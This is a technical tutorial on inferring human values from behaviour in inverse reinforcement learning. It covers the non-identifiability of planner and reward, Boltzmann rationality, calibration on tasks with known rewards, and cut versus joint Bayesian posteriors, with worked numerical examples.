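# Separating a person's values from their mistakes: calibration on tasks with known rewards, and demonstrations in varied environments

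## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices by the 1980s. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000, largely because nobody could write down the goals a robot ought to pursue. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and report that in each, many different sets of wants lead to the same behaviour. Mistakes make the problem harder, because people often fail to do what would serve their own ends. An observer therefore has to assume something about how well a person pursues a goal before inferring the goal from their behaviour.

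*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Almost anyone would conclude that the student wanted to submit on time but underestimated the work, an error called the planning fallacy. But the student's actions also fit other explanations. The student may have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Or the student may enjoy long nights of writing and give too much weight to immediate pleasure. A software assistant acting on this last explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

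### Reward, planner and policy

The person being observed, called the demonstrator, acts in an environment. The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics T, which give the probability of each next state after each action. For the student, a state could be the number of days left and pages written, the actions could be writing and resting, and the dynamics would include how many pages a day of writing produces.

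A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the demonstrator wants. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The planner p is the rule that turns a reward function and an environment into a policy, so π = p(R) when the environment is held fixed. Of the three, only the policy shows in behaviour. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. For example, a student with the planning fallacy has a planner that uses the wrong T, one in which the student finishes pages faster than in reality.

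The observer sees π, usually knows the environment, and wants R. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, p and R, and the usual way out is to fix p by assumption. Perfect optimality is the simplest choice, but a single slip by the demonstrator can then throw the inference off. Most work assumes Boltzmann choice instead, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over every action a′ available in state s.

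Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum is over actions a′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of later rewards. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks the better one half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%.

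This allows for errors, but only errors that scatter around the right answer. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)],

so whatever a person does more than half the time in a two-way choice comes out as the thing the person values more. If a student starts too late on nine papers out of ten, then at β = 1 the observer will conclude that starting late is worth ln 9, about 2.2 units, more than starting early. Rohin Shah, first author of the paper with the student in it, told Daniel Filan in a December 2020 interview that he had come to think Boltzmann choice a reasonable model for an observer who does not know which biases are at work, since every action gets some probability and better actions get more. He still expected it to lead to the wrong reward where people err systematically.

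Even the scatter in a person's choices need not be error. Rawat and Rust derive the Boltzmann formula for someone who never makes a mistake. Suppose each action carries a small extra payoff, drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution, that the person can see and the observer cannot. If the person always takes the best action, counting these extras, their choice frequencies follow the formula, with β equal to one over the scale of the extras. (Q must then allow for future extras, which replaces the maximum in its definition with a smoothed one.) Economists generally interpret the randomness this way, while some machine learning researchers treat it as imperfect optimisation. When a person passes up the better-looking action one time in twenty, their behaviour does not show which interpretation is correct.

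### Any reward fits any behaviour

An observer cannot learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This holds even if the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and the demonstrator's policy, so that further observation would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

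To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that could not have produced it, and it rules out no reward functions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward that reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly but are odd descriptions of a person. They call these pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner from the proof, p_π, has the same output for every reward, and it can go with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It goes with R_π, a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does in each state and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner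 takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it goes with −R_π.

More generally, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to a reward R as p would respond to −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who pursues R with a certain competence behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is incompetent to the same degree. The table applies all of this to the student.

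| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would do if it maximised this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates writing speed, otherwise sensible | Submitting on time | Get the student to start earlier |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the student did | Keep things as they were, missed deadline included |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the student did | Prevent every choice the student would make |
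| Negative of the sensible planner | Missing the deadline | Delay the paper |

With a zero reward, or a reward for whatever happened, the student made no mistakes, while with the anti-greedy planner every action was a mistake. The student's behaviour gives no evidence for one row over another.

An assistant that acts on the wrong row can do very badly. A policy's regret under a reward function R is the highest total reward any policy could earn under R, minus the total that this policy earns. Suppose that under some R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and that an assistant unsure of the reward follows a policy that earns x. If R is right, its regret is 10 − x. If −R is right, it earns −x when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 10 + x. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Applying the same argument to the R with the widest gap between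 best and worst shows that, for any policy the assistant might follow, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half of the greatest regret possible. This includes the policy of doing nothing, so the assistant cannot avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

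### Whether simplicity can choose between explanations

Impossibility results of this type are common in learning theory, and the standard remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this remedy fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

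Suppose the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward fitting the policy π is a million bits long. Applying that planner to that reward produces π. A few more instructions can turn π into the indifferent planner and supply the zero reward, or turn π into the reward R_π and supply the greedy rule. If the extra instructions come to 200 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so all three are almost as short as the shortest explanation. Flipping the signs of a pair adds only two minus signs. Since flipping twice restores the original, the lengths of a pair and its negative differ by at most that small amount.

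Changing the measure of simplicity does not get rid of these planner-reward pairs. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent planner, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. Asking only for a simple reward favours the zero reward, and asking only for a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs as they stand, but an explanation that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest can meet this requirement. In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong said that the simplest accounts of human behaviour tend to be that humans are fully rational, fully anti-rational, or have no preferences.

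A good objection is that the proof shows the degenerate pairs are close in length to the shortest explanation, but not that they are shorter than the right one. The shortest program for the student's behaviour may be the sensible account, in which a slightly overconfident planner acts on a wish to submit on time. Every degenerate pair has to generate the same behaviour, so the shortest way to write one would then be to write the sensible pair and add a wrapper, which makes it longer. Always choosing the shortest pair would therefore give the right answer. Physics seems similar. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and although one can always construct a degenerate "law" that merely lists everything that happens, few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

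The objection is logically correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, but they only conjecture informally that the sensible pair is more complex. Some of their support for this conjecture shows only that the sensible pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour.

One of their reasons is stronger. A sensible pair of planner and reward specifies how large a mistake the person is making in every situation. They cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner must include the size of each such effect, and the planner and reward together must classify it as a bias rather than a taste. If no short rule can extract these facts from the policy, the sensible pair contains information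 the policy lacks and must be longer. Nobody has found such a rule, though that is weak evidence that none exists.

The parallel with physics also fails because more data does not help here. Program length depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change a comparison by more than the few bits at issue. In physics, rival theories usually make different predictions somewhere, so observations eventually outweigh the effect of the language. The student's sensible pair and its negative predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the gap between them stays at a few bits, and which one is simpler depends on an arbitrary choice of language. Simplicity might still favour the right pair, but nobody has given a reason to think that it does for human beings, and an observer who relied on it could not check whether it did. Simplicity can still support other assumptions. Shah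 pointed out to Filan that even the idea that a person plans "the same way" in two situations means little unless one prefers simple planners, because a sufficiently contrived planner can do anything in each.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Rewards are ambiguous in other ways too, and only some of these ambiguities matter. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish three kinds, building on a classification by Amin and Singh.

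Some reward functions differ only in notation. Adding 5 to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change the ranking of policies. Under Boltzmann choice, doubling R and halving β gives the same behaviour, so behaviour on one task with an unknown reward is not enough to determine β and the scale of R separately. This does not matter for an assistant that only needs to know which outcome is better.

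A more serious ambiguity comes from watching someone in too few environments. If the river path is the shortest way to work, a man who takes it every day may like the river or may like short walks. This problem arises even when the observer knows the planner. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, while a reward function contains |S||A|. For ten states and two actions, the policy provides ten numbers from which to infer twenty. They also give a formula, R(s, a) = ln π(a | s), that always yields a wrong reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, in the version where the person expects to go on choosing noisily, the value of arriving in any state is ln Σ exp Q(s, a). If Q = ln π, the sum is the total of the action probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The value of every next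 state is therefore zero, Q equals R, and the formula returns the observed policy. Like the greedy pair, it rewards the person for doing whatever they do. Observing the person under different dynamics can remove most of this ambiguity, provided the planner is known.

Unknown rationality is the third source of ambiguity, and observing a person in more environments does not necessarily remove it. A planner that ignores the reward can still match the person's behaviour if it has a fixed policy for each environment. Reversing the sign of the reward is a worse problem because it doesn't require such a contrived planner. A person who maximises R in every environment behaves exactly like one who minimises −R.

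Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice is rational under both explanations because her beliefs about Bob's cards also differ.

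Looking inside Alice's head might settle the question, if one could find the step that estimates Bob's hand and see whether it uses the cards or his behaviour. That requires knowing which parts of a brain represent what. In his 2020 talk, Armstrong drew a simple agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action. He then erased the labels and pointed out that the diagram would work equally well with the two swapped.

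### What has to come from outside the behaviour

Paul Christiano described this difficulty in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought this problem was wide open. Interviewing the person adds nothing by itself, because the table already includes their answer to every question anyone could ask. Those answers are also actions, and treating them as sincere and well informed requires a further assumption about how the person's values lead to their actions.

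Christiano argues that an observer who only wants to predict or imitate a person can keep making their model of the person more accurate. A perfectly accurate model would imitate the person perfectly, including mistakes such as missed deadlines. To do better than the person, the observer has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and improving the model's accuracy doesn't identify them. "The error model isn't an afterthought," Christiano wrote; "it's the main affair." A crude error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, because people are close to rational in them. He doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

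Separating values from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that behaviour cannot confirm. People judge one another's aims and errors all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, people must already share such assumptions. Every working method of inverse reinforcement learning, including Boltzmann choice, also relies on them.

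*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption explicit. Its method recovers rewards from several imperfect demonstrators without any model of how they choose. For each demonstrator, the user states a limit ε on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. A tight enough limit excludes the negative of the true reward, because a competent person's behaviour would score very badly under that reward. But the limit comes from the user, not from the demonstrations. A constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, also satisfies every limit, so the method needs further devices to exclude it.

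An observer who declares how rational someone is has already assumed much of the answer. Three other approaches require weaker assumptions. First, the observer can watch the person on a calibration task, where the reward is known, and use it to estimate the planner before turning to a target task, where the reward is unknown. For example, the observer could watch Alice play a hand in which she plainly wants the money. Second, the observer can change the environment's dynamics or the available options and see how behaviour responds. Alice's choice would be far more informative if she had seen Bob's cards. Third, the observer can assume that people share tastes or biases, so that evidence about one person bears on another. Each approach still rests on a normative assumption, for instance that Alice really does want the money in the calibration hand, or that she reasons the same way in the next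 one.

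## How a task with a known reward measures a person's bias

If Alice is playing a hand of poker purely for money, every chip she loses through poor play is evidence about her planner. An observer can use this evidence to estimate the planner's parameters. By assuming that those parameters stay the same on a target task, the observer can then infer her reward from her behaviour on that task.

### The calibration likelihood and the joint posterior

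The observer starts with a family of planners that differ in a few numbers. Two are enough here: the inverse temperature β, which sets how noisy the choices are, and a bias parameter b, such as the weight a person puts on the future. Write R_c for the known reward and D_c for the choices a₁, …, aₙ that the person makes in situations s₁, …, sₙ. The likelihood of a pair (β, b) is the probability that a person with those parameters would make exactly these choices:

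P(D_c | R_c, β, b) = Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R_c, β, b), multiplying over all n choices.

The observer knows everything on the right except β and b. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over them:

P(β, b | D_c) ∝ P(β, b) · P(D_c | R_c, β, b).

The target task supplies a second set of choices, D_t, and an unknown reward R. If the person has the same β and b on both tasks, and the observer's prior treats R as independent of them, the joint posterior is

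P(R, β, b | D_c, D_t) ∝ P(R) · P(β, b) · P(D_c | R_c, β, b) · P(D_t | R, β, b).

Only R matters, so the observer integrates over β and b. The result is an average of the conclusions about R under different planners, with more weight on planners that fit the choices well.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use a simpler version of this. They give the demonstrator a reward function to pursue and pick the single β that makes the resulting choices most likely. In simulations where the person follows the Boltzmann formula, four randomly chosen reward functions with five responses to each are enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. These simulations don't test whether a real person would adopt a reward that an experimenter assigns. But β can't be identified without some known reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement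 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

### Measuring noise

Suppose the person has no systematic bias and makes 100 choices between two options, one of which pays €1 more than the other. They pick the better one 73 times. Under Boltzmann choice the log-odds of the better option equal β times the payoff gap, so the estimate is β = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99. For n choices at a payoff gap Δ, with a proportion p of them correct, the standard error is about

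1 / (Δ √(n p (1 − p))) = 1 / √(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23.

The 95% interval for β therefore runs from about 0.55 to 1.44.

On the target task, the person chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. The log-odds are ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99, and dividing by the β estimate of 0.99 gives a gap of about 2.0 in favour of tea. Dividing by the two ends of the interval for β gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.6. This range reflects only calibration error, because the calculation treats the 88% as exact. An observer who skipped calibration and assumed β = 3 would have estimated the gap at 0.66, well outside the range. An assistant should pay €1 extra for tea if the gap is 2.0, but not if it is 0.66.

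A hundred choices measure β less precisely when the payoff gap is very small or very large. If the payoffs had differed by only 10 cents, the person would have been right about 52% of the time, and the standard error would have been 2.0, twice β itself. With €10 at stake, a person with β near 1 will almost certainly get all 100 choices right, but so would a person with β = 5, so a perfect score rules out only values of β below about 0.35 at the usual 5% level. For a person with β = 1, the most informative gap is about €2.40, where they choose correctly 92% of the time and the standard error falls to 0.15. The observer doesn't know β in advance, so it makes sense to start with a range of gaps and then concentrate on those where the person makes occasional mistakes.

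Huge gaps can still help distinguish between models of how people make mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a rival model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. A person who fits this model gets an easy €10 question wrong about once in twenty tries, which a Boltzmann chooser with β near 1 would practically never do. The choice of model also affects the estimate for the target task, since under the rival model the same 73% and 88% imply β ≈ 1.13 and a gap of about 2.2.

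### Both tasks need the same unit of reward

The β of 0.99 in the example is measured per euro. If the observer counts in cents, the payoff gap becomes 100 and β becomes 0.0099, but the predicted choices stay the same. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that the same trade-off holds for any positive rescaling, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale. Ghosal and colleagues observe that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Without a stated reward unit, a β of 1 could describe a person of any reliability.

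A calibrated β can be applied to another task only if rewards on both tasks are measured in the same unit. The tea result means that the preference for tea affects this person's choices as strongly as €2 would. Treating that preference as a €2 benefit also requires assuming that choices at the tea counter are as noisy, per euro of value, as choices in the calibration task. If the person is in a hurry at the counter and β is 0.5 there, the true benefit is about €4.

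Researchers often fix the scale by normalising rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights on an option's features to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the fitted products of weight and inverse temperature for two features are 3 and 1, the inverse temperature must be 4 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. This works only if the comparisons vary the features independently, since otherwise the products cannot be identified. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* instead sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1.

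Such conventions remove the ambiguity within a task, but they don't by themselves give two tasks a common unit. A person whose β is 1 per euro has a β of 10 on the 0-to-1 scale if prizes run from nothing to €10, and 100 if they run up to €100. An observer who used the 10 from the smaller task in the larger one would overestimate every reward gap there by a factor of ten.

This problem does not arise in the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. Every reward function in their grid world assigns values to four colours of tile, and the researchers scale each set of four values to the same length, for both the calibration and target rewards. This scaling also limits their recommendation to err on the low side when β is uncertain. A β that is too low mostly makes the observer less sure of the answer if the length of the reward vector is fixed, but it inflates the estimate when the scale is free.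 In the tea example, the gap of 3.6 comes from the β of 0.55 at the bottom of the interval.

With any positive β, the assistant concludes that the person prefers tea, so the unit matters only when the assistant has to weigh tea against something else, such as money or another person's wishes.

### Measuring a systematic bias

Suppose the person multiplies later payoffs by a weight b. Offered N now or L later, they choose the later payoff with log-odds β(bL − N). If they choose each option half the time when offered 6 now or 10 later, the log-odds are zero, so 10b = 6 and b = 0.6, whatever β is.

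On the target task, the same person is indifferent between an evening off today and a finished paper next month. An observer who assumed no bias would conclude that the two are worth the same. With b = 0.6, indifference means that the paper is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67 evenings. The correction can reverse a ranking. If the evening is worth 7 and the paper 10, the person takes the evening, because 7 is more than 0.6 × 10, and the uncalibrated observer wrongly concludes that the evening is worth more. The calibrated observer concludes only that the paper is probably worth less than 1.67 evenings. Choosing the paper would have been much stronger evidence of what the person values, because they would have chosen it despite the bias.

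Measuring b and β takes different questions. Choices near the point of indifference are the most informative about b, but a choice at exact indifference contains no information about β. A second question, such as a choice between 5 now and 10 later, can measure β. The person with b = 0.6 values the later payoff at 6, which is 1 more than the immediate payoff, so if they choose the later payoff 73% of the time, β is about 1.

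If the observer leaves out b, β absorbs the bias. Suppose the observer has equal numbers of answers to those two questions and fits β alone, treating the payoffs at face value. The person seems indifferent to a gain of 4 and only mildly attracted by a gain of 5, so the best fit is β ≈ 0.115, close to random choice. If the observer then uses this β for tea and coffee, where both options are immediate and the bias has no effect, they infer from the 88% a gap of 17 instead of 2.

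Ghosal and colleagues found a version of this effect in simulation. They built demonstrators with a fixed bias and computed the best-fitting β separately for each of many reward functions. The fitted β hardly varied across rewards for short-sighted demonstrators, but it varied much more for demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. So a person's fitted β can change with the reward even when their bias stays the same, if the observer's family of planners leaves out that bias.

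A single indifference point also fits several biases. Suppose the delay on the target task is three times as long as in calibration. If the person discounts at a constant rate, the weight on the later payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.6³ ≈ 0.22, and indifference means the later option is worth 4.6 times the immediate one. If the person applies a one-off penalty to any delayed payoff, the weight stays at 0.6 and the ratio is 1.67. Under hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for a delay t, the weight falls to 1/3 and the ratio is 3.

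More calibration can separate these. Shah and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later sometimes take $100 at once over $110 the next day. A one-off penalty or a hyperbolic curve can produce that reversal, but constant discounting cannot. It is still uncertain whether people foresee their own reversals. In Shah and colleagues' navigation example, a simulated agent that fails to anticipate temptation heads for a large reward by a route that passes a small one, and gets stuck at the small one. An agent that anticipates the temptation takes a longer and more dangerous route to stay away from the small reward. Simple choices between two sums of money would not tell these agents apart, so a calibration task has to use the same parts of the planner as the target task.

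The 0.6 is a bias only because the observer has decided that the known reward counts both payoffs at face value. The same choices could also come from caring less about what happens to oneself later, in which case the 0.6 belongs in the reward and the person has made no mistake.

### Plugging in an estimate or keeping the uncertainty

The common shortcut is to estimate β and b from the calibration task, then treat the estimates as exact on the target task. *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling* (Lipman and Rodriguez, 2024) compares this shortcut with two alternatives in analyses where one stage feeds the next, and warns that it tends to understate the uncertainty in the final answer. In the tea example, if the 88% comes from 100 choices, an observer who treats β = 0.99 as exact will report a range of 1.4 to 2.6 for the gap. Including the error in β widens the range to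 about 1.2 to 3.8.

The joint posterior includes that error automatically. It also lets the target choices change the estimate of β, which helps only if the observer's model of the target task is right. Suppose the target task also includes a choice between two umbrellas. The observer is certain that the person values one umbrella €1 more than the other, but the true gap is €2, and the person picks the better umbrella 88 times out of 100. The joint analysis pools these choices with the calibration data, giving 161 correct out of 200 at a supposed gap of €1, and β rises from 0.99 to 1.42. The inferred gap between tea and coffee then shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4, even though the tea data and the calibration were both sound.

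Statisticians have studied this kind of contamination in models built from separate parts, or modules. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with 100 clean measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 more that are all too high by about 1. The analyst knows that the second batch may be off, but expects an error of only about 0.1. The clean measurements average 0.06, but the joint posterior for the quantity centres on about 0.5 and predicts the clean data worse than the prior does.

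Their remedy is the cut posterior. It keeps the full uncertainty from the first module but does not let the second module change it. In the notation used here,

P_cut(R, β, b) = P(β, b | D_c) · P(R | D_t, β, b).

Lipman and Rodriguez's method is to draw many values of (β, b) from the calibration posterior, infer R separately for each, and pool the results. They prove that, of all the distributions that leave the calibration posterior unchanged, the pooled distribution is the closest to the joint posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

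| Method | Uncertainty in β and b | Can target choices change β and b? | Safer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Ignored | No | Calibration data are plentiful and informative |
| Cut | Kept | No | Calibration data are limited and the target model is doubtful |
| Joint | Kept | Yes | Calibration data are limited and both models are sound |

The choice between the cut and joint versions depends on how wrong the analyst thinks the target model is. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, prove that if the model is badly wrong, the cut posterior converges on the true shared parameters as data accumulate, but the joint posterior does not. If the model is only slightly wrong, cutting discards useful information and adds variance for little gain in accuracy. Analysts can also compromise by giving the target data partial influence. *Bayesian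 Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes a setting that ranges from 0 (the cut posterior) to 1 (the joint posterior). Frazier and Nott prove that, under fairly general conditions, a well-chosen compromise is more accurate than the cut posterior.

A better fit to the target choices is a poor reason to prefer the joint version, because the aim is to find R, and a distorted β can improve the predictions while making the estimate of R worse. The same problem appears in the example from Jacob and colleagues, where the joint posterior predicts the contaminated measurements better than the cut posterior does but gets the underlying quantity wrong.

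All three methods assume that β and b mean the same thing on both tasks, and calibration depends entirely on this assumption. Jacob and colleagues point out that using one symbol for a parameter in two modules is itself an assumption, which analysts should generally challenge.

### What calibration rules out

Calibration eliminates some of the planners that cause trouble in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Suppose a person chooses between left and right in one environment under two known rewards, R_c and −R_c. Left is rewarded more under R_c, and right is rewarded more under −R_c. The person mostly goes left under R_c (policy π_L) and mostly goes right under −R_c (policy π_R).

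A planner that ignores the reward must produce the same policy both times, but the person's two policies differ, so no such planner fits. Suppose a planner p does fit, so that p(R_c) = π_L and p(−R_c) = π_R. Its negative, −p, gives (−p)(R_c) = p(−R_c) = π_R, but the person's policy under R_c was π_L. So −p does not fit, which rules out the sign flip on this task.

The test results have to distinguish between possible planners. If left always paid more, a planner that always returns "left" would fit perfectly. If the person chose at random under both rewards, the observer couldn't rule out either the reward-ignoring planner or the negative one. When the person does respond to payoffs, a modest amount of data is decisive. For the person who was right 73 times out of 100, the choices are (73/27)⁴⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, times as likely under β = 0.99 as under β = −0.99.

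### Why the target reward is still open

These exclusions apply to the calibration task. Without an assumption that connects the two tasks, they imply nothing about the target. Let the calibration data be any list of environments Mᵢ, known rewards Rᵢ and observed policies πᵢ. Let the person follow policy π_t in a target environment M_t that is not on the list, and pick any reward function R at all. Now define a planner q as follows:

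q(Mᵢ, Rᵢ) = πᵢ for every calibration task, and q(M_t, R′) = π_t for every reward R′.

This planner matches all the calibration data, and together with R it reproduces the target behaviour. Since R was arbitrary, calibration has not ruled out any target reward. The proof still holds if more calibration tasks are added to the list. If the target environment is on the list, the observer can rule out any known reward that produced different behaviour there, but cannot rule out rewards that were not tested.

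A less artificial q could be a sensible planner on every calibration task and the negative of a sensible planner on the target task, paired with the reverse of the true reward. Such a person would play well for money in a laboratory and reliably defeat their own purposes at home. Few people would believe this about Alice, but the calibration data alone provide no evidence against it.

The assumption that the planner stays the same therefore carries the whole inference. In the joint posterior it takes the form of a single β and a single b that appear in both likelihoods. Suppose the observer writes β_c and b_c for the calibration task and β_t and b_t for the target, and gives the two pairs independent priors. The posterior then splits into a product:

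P(β_c, b_c | D_c) · P(R, β_t, b_t | D_t).

The calibration data appear only in the first factor and R only in the second, so calibration doesn't change what the observer concludes about R. For the tea drinker, the observer can infer from the 88% only that β_t times the gap is 1.99. The gap could be any positive number, and if β_t might be negative, it could also be any negative number.

Observers can choose an assumption between these extremes. If β on the target could be anywhere from half to twice its calibrated value, then the gap could still be anywhere from about 1 to 4, even after perfect calibration. How far people's biases shift between tasks is an empirical question. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. They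 also have to favor simple planners in order to exclude ones like q.

Some methods let the planner change and specify how. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines two sets of demonstrations from one person, the second recorded after asking the person to attend to features they had neglected. The method assumes one reward for both sets but a separate β for each feature in each set, and assigns a high β to the features the person was told to watch. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give every single judgement its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice between two answers reflects a cognitive bias, and β is then

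β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β drops around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of being biased gets β ≈ 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets β ≈ 0.02.

This method relies on the language model's verdicts instead of assuming a constant planner, and those verdicts also need calibrating. For some biases they tended to be backwards, so Horter and colleagues use 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide whether to reverse them. A low β makes a suspect choice count for less, but as long as β is positive, the choice still counts in favour of whatever the person picked. In the example of the evening and the paper, b = 0.6 lets the observer learn that the option the person turned down might be worth more, which a low β cannot do.

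Even an observer who correctly assumes a constant planner and has measured it perfectly may not recover the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when β is known, the behaviour of a Boltzmann chooser determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which is like paying people for reaching a halfway point and charging them the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when they leave it. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither change can alter the difference in reward between tea and coffee in a single choice. In tasks with many steps, however, these changes produce different rewards that all fit the behaviour, and the best action can differ between them once the dynamics change.

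## When a reward can be treated as known

Calibration takes the reward as given and attributes everything else in a person's choices to the planner, so an error in the assumed reward leads to an error in the inferred planner. Observers usually get a known reward by paying people for outcomes, giving them a score to maximise, or watching a contest in which winning is clearly the aim. Rawat and Rust use the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In all these cases the observer knows the scoring rule exactly, but still has to assume that the person wants what it rewards.

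### Paying people for outcomes

Experimental economists met this problem early because they wanted to test market theories on people whose preferences they couldn't see. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out a solution called induced value theory, in which the experimenter uses payments to create the preferences.

Suppose an experimenter promises to buy back worthless tokens, and pays €10 for a participant's first token, €7 for the second and €4 for the third. If tokens cost €5 each, the participant makes a profit of €5 by buying one, €7 by buying two and €6 by buying three. Anyone who prefers more money to less should buy two, so buying three is a €1 mistake. Smith later compared a participant without such a promise to an investor whose Chrysler shares carried no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

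The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the participant values money. Write V(q) for the buy-back value of q tokens, m for the price of a token, and U for the participant's utility of money. The participant chooses q to maximise U(V(q) − mq). Treating q as continuous, the best choice satisfies

U′ · (V′(q) − m) = 0.

As long as more money is better, U′ is positive and cancels, leaving V′(q) = m, so a millionaire and a student should buy the same number of tokens.

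The theory needs three conditions, which Smith had named by 1982. Nonsatiation means that participants always prefer more of the payment to less. Saliency means that the payment depends on their choices in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up fails this condition. Dominance means that the payment outweighs anything else they care about during the task, such as the effort of thinking. Even when all three hold, U drops out only if outcomes are certain and choices are free of noise. Under Boltzmann choice, U still affects what people choose, so a calibrated β partly reflects how much each person values a euro.

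### Inferring what tennis servers believe

Professional athletes play for higher stakes than most laboratories can offer, and they have practised for years. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used professional tennis to study beliefs. In tennis, one player serves for a whole game, and the first player with at least four points and a lead of two wins it. The server has two attempts to land each serve, and can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They downloaded data on 548,302 serves in 3,587 matches from the Match Charting Project, a crowdsourced record of matches. Most of their analysis covers ten server-receiver pairings on hard courts, among six men who had all been ranked first in the world.

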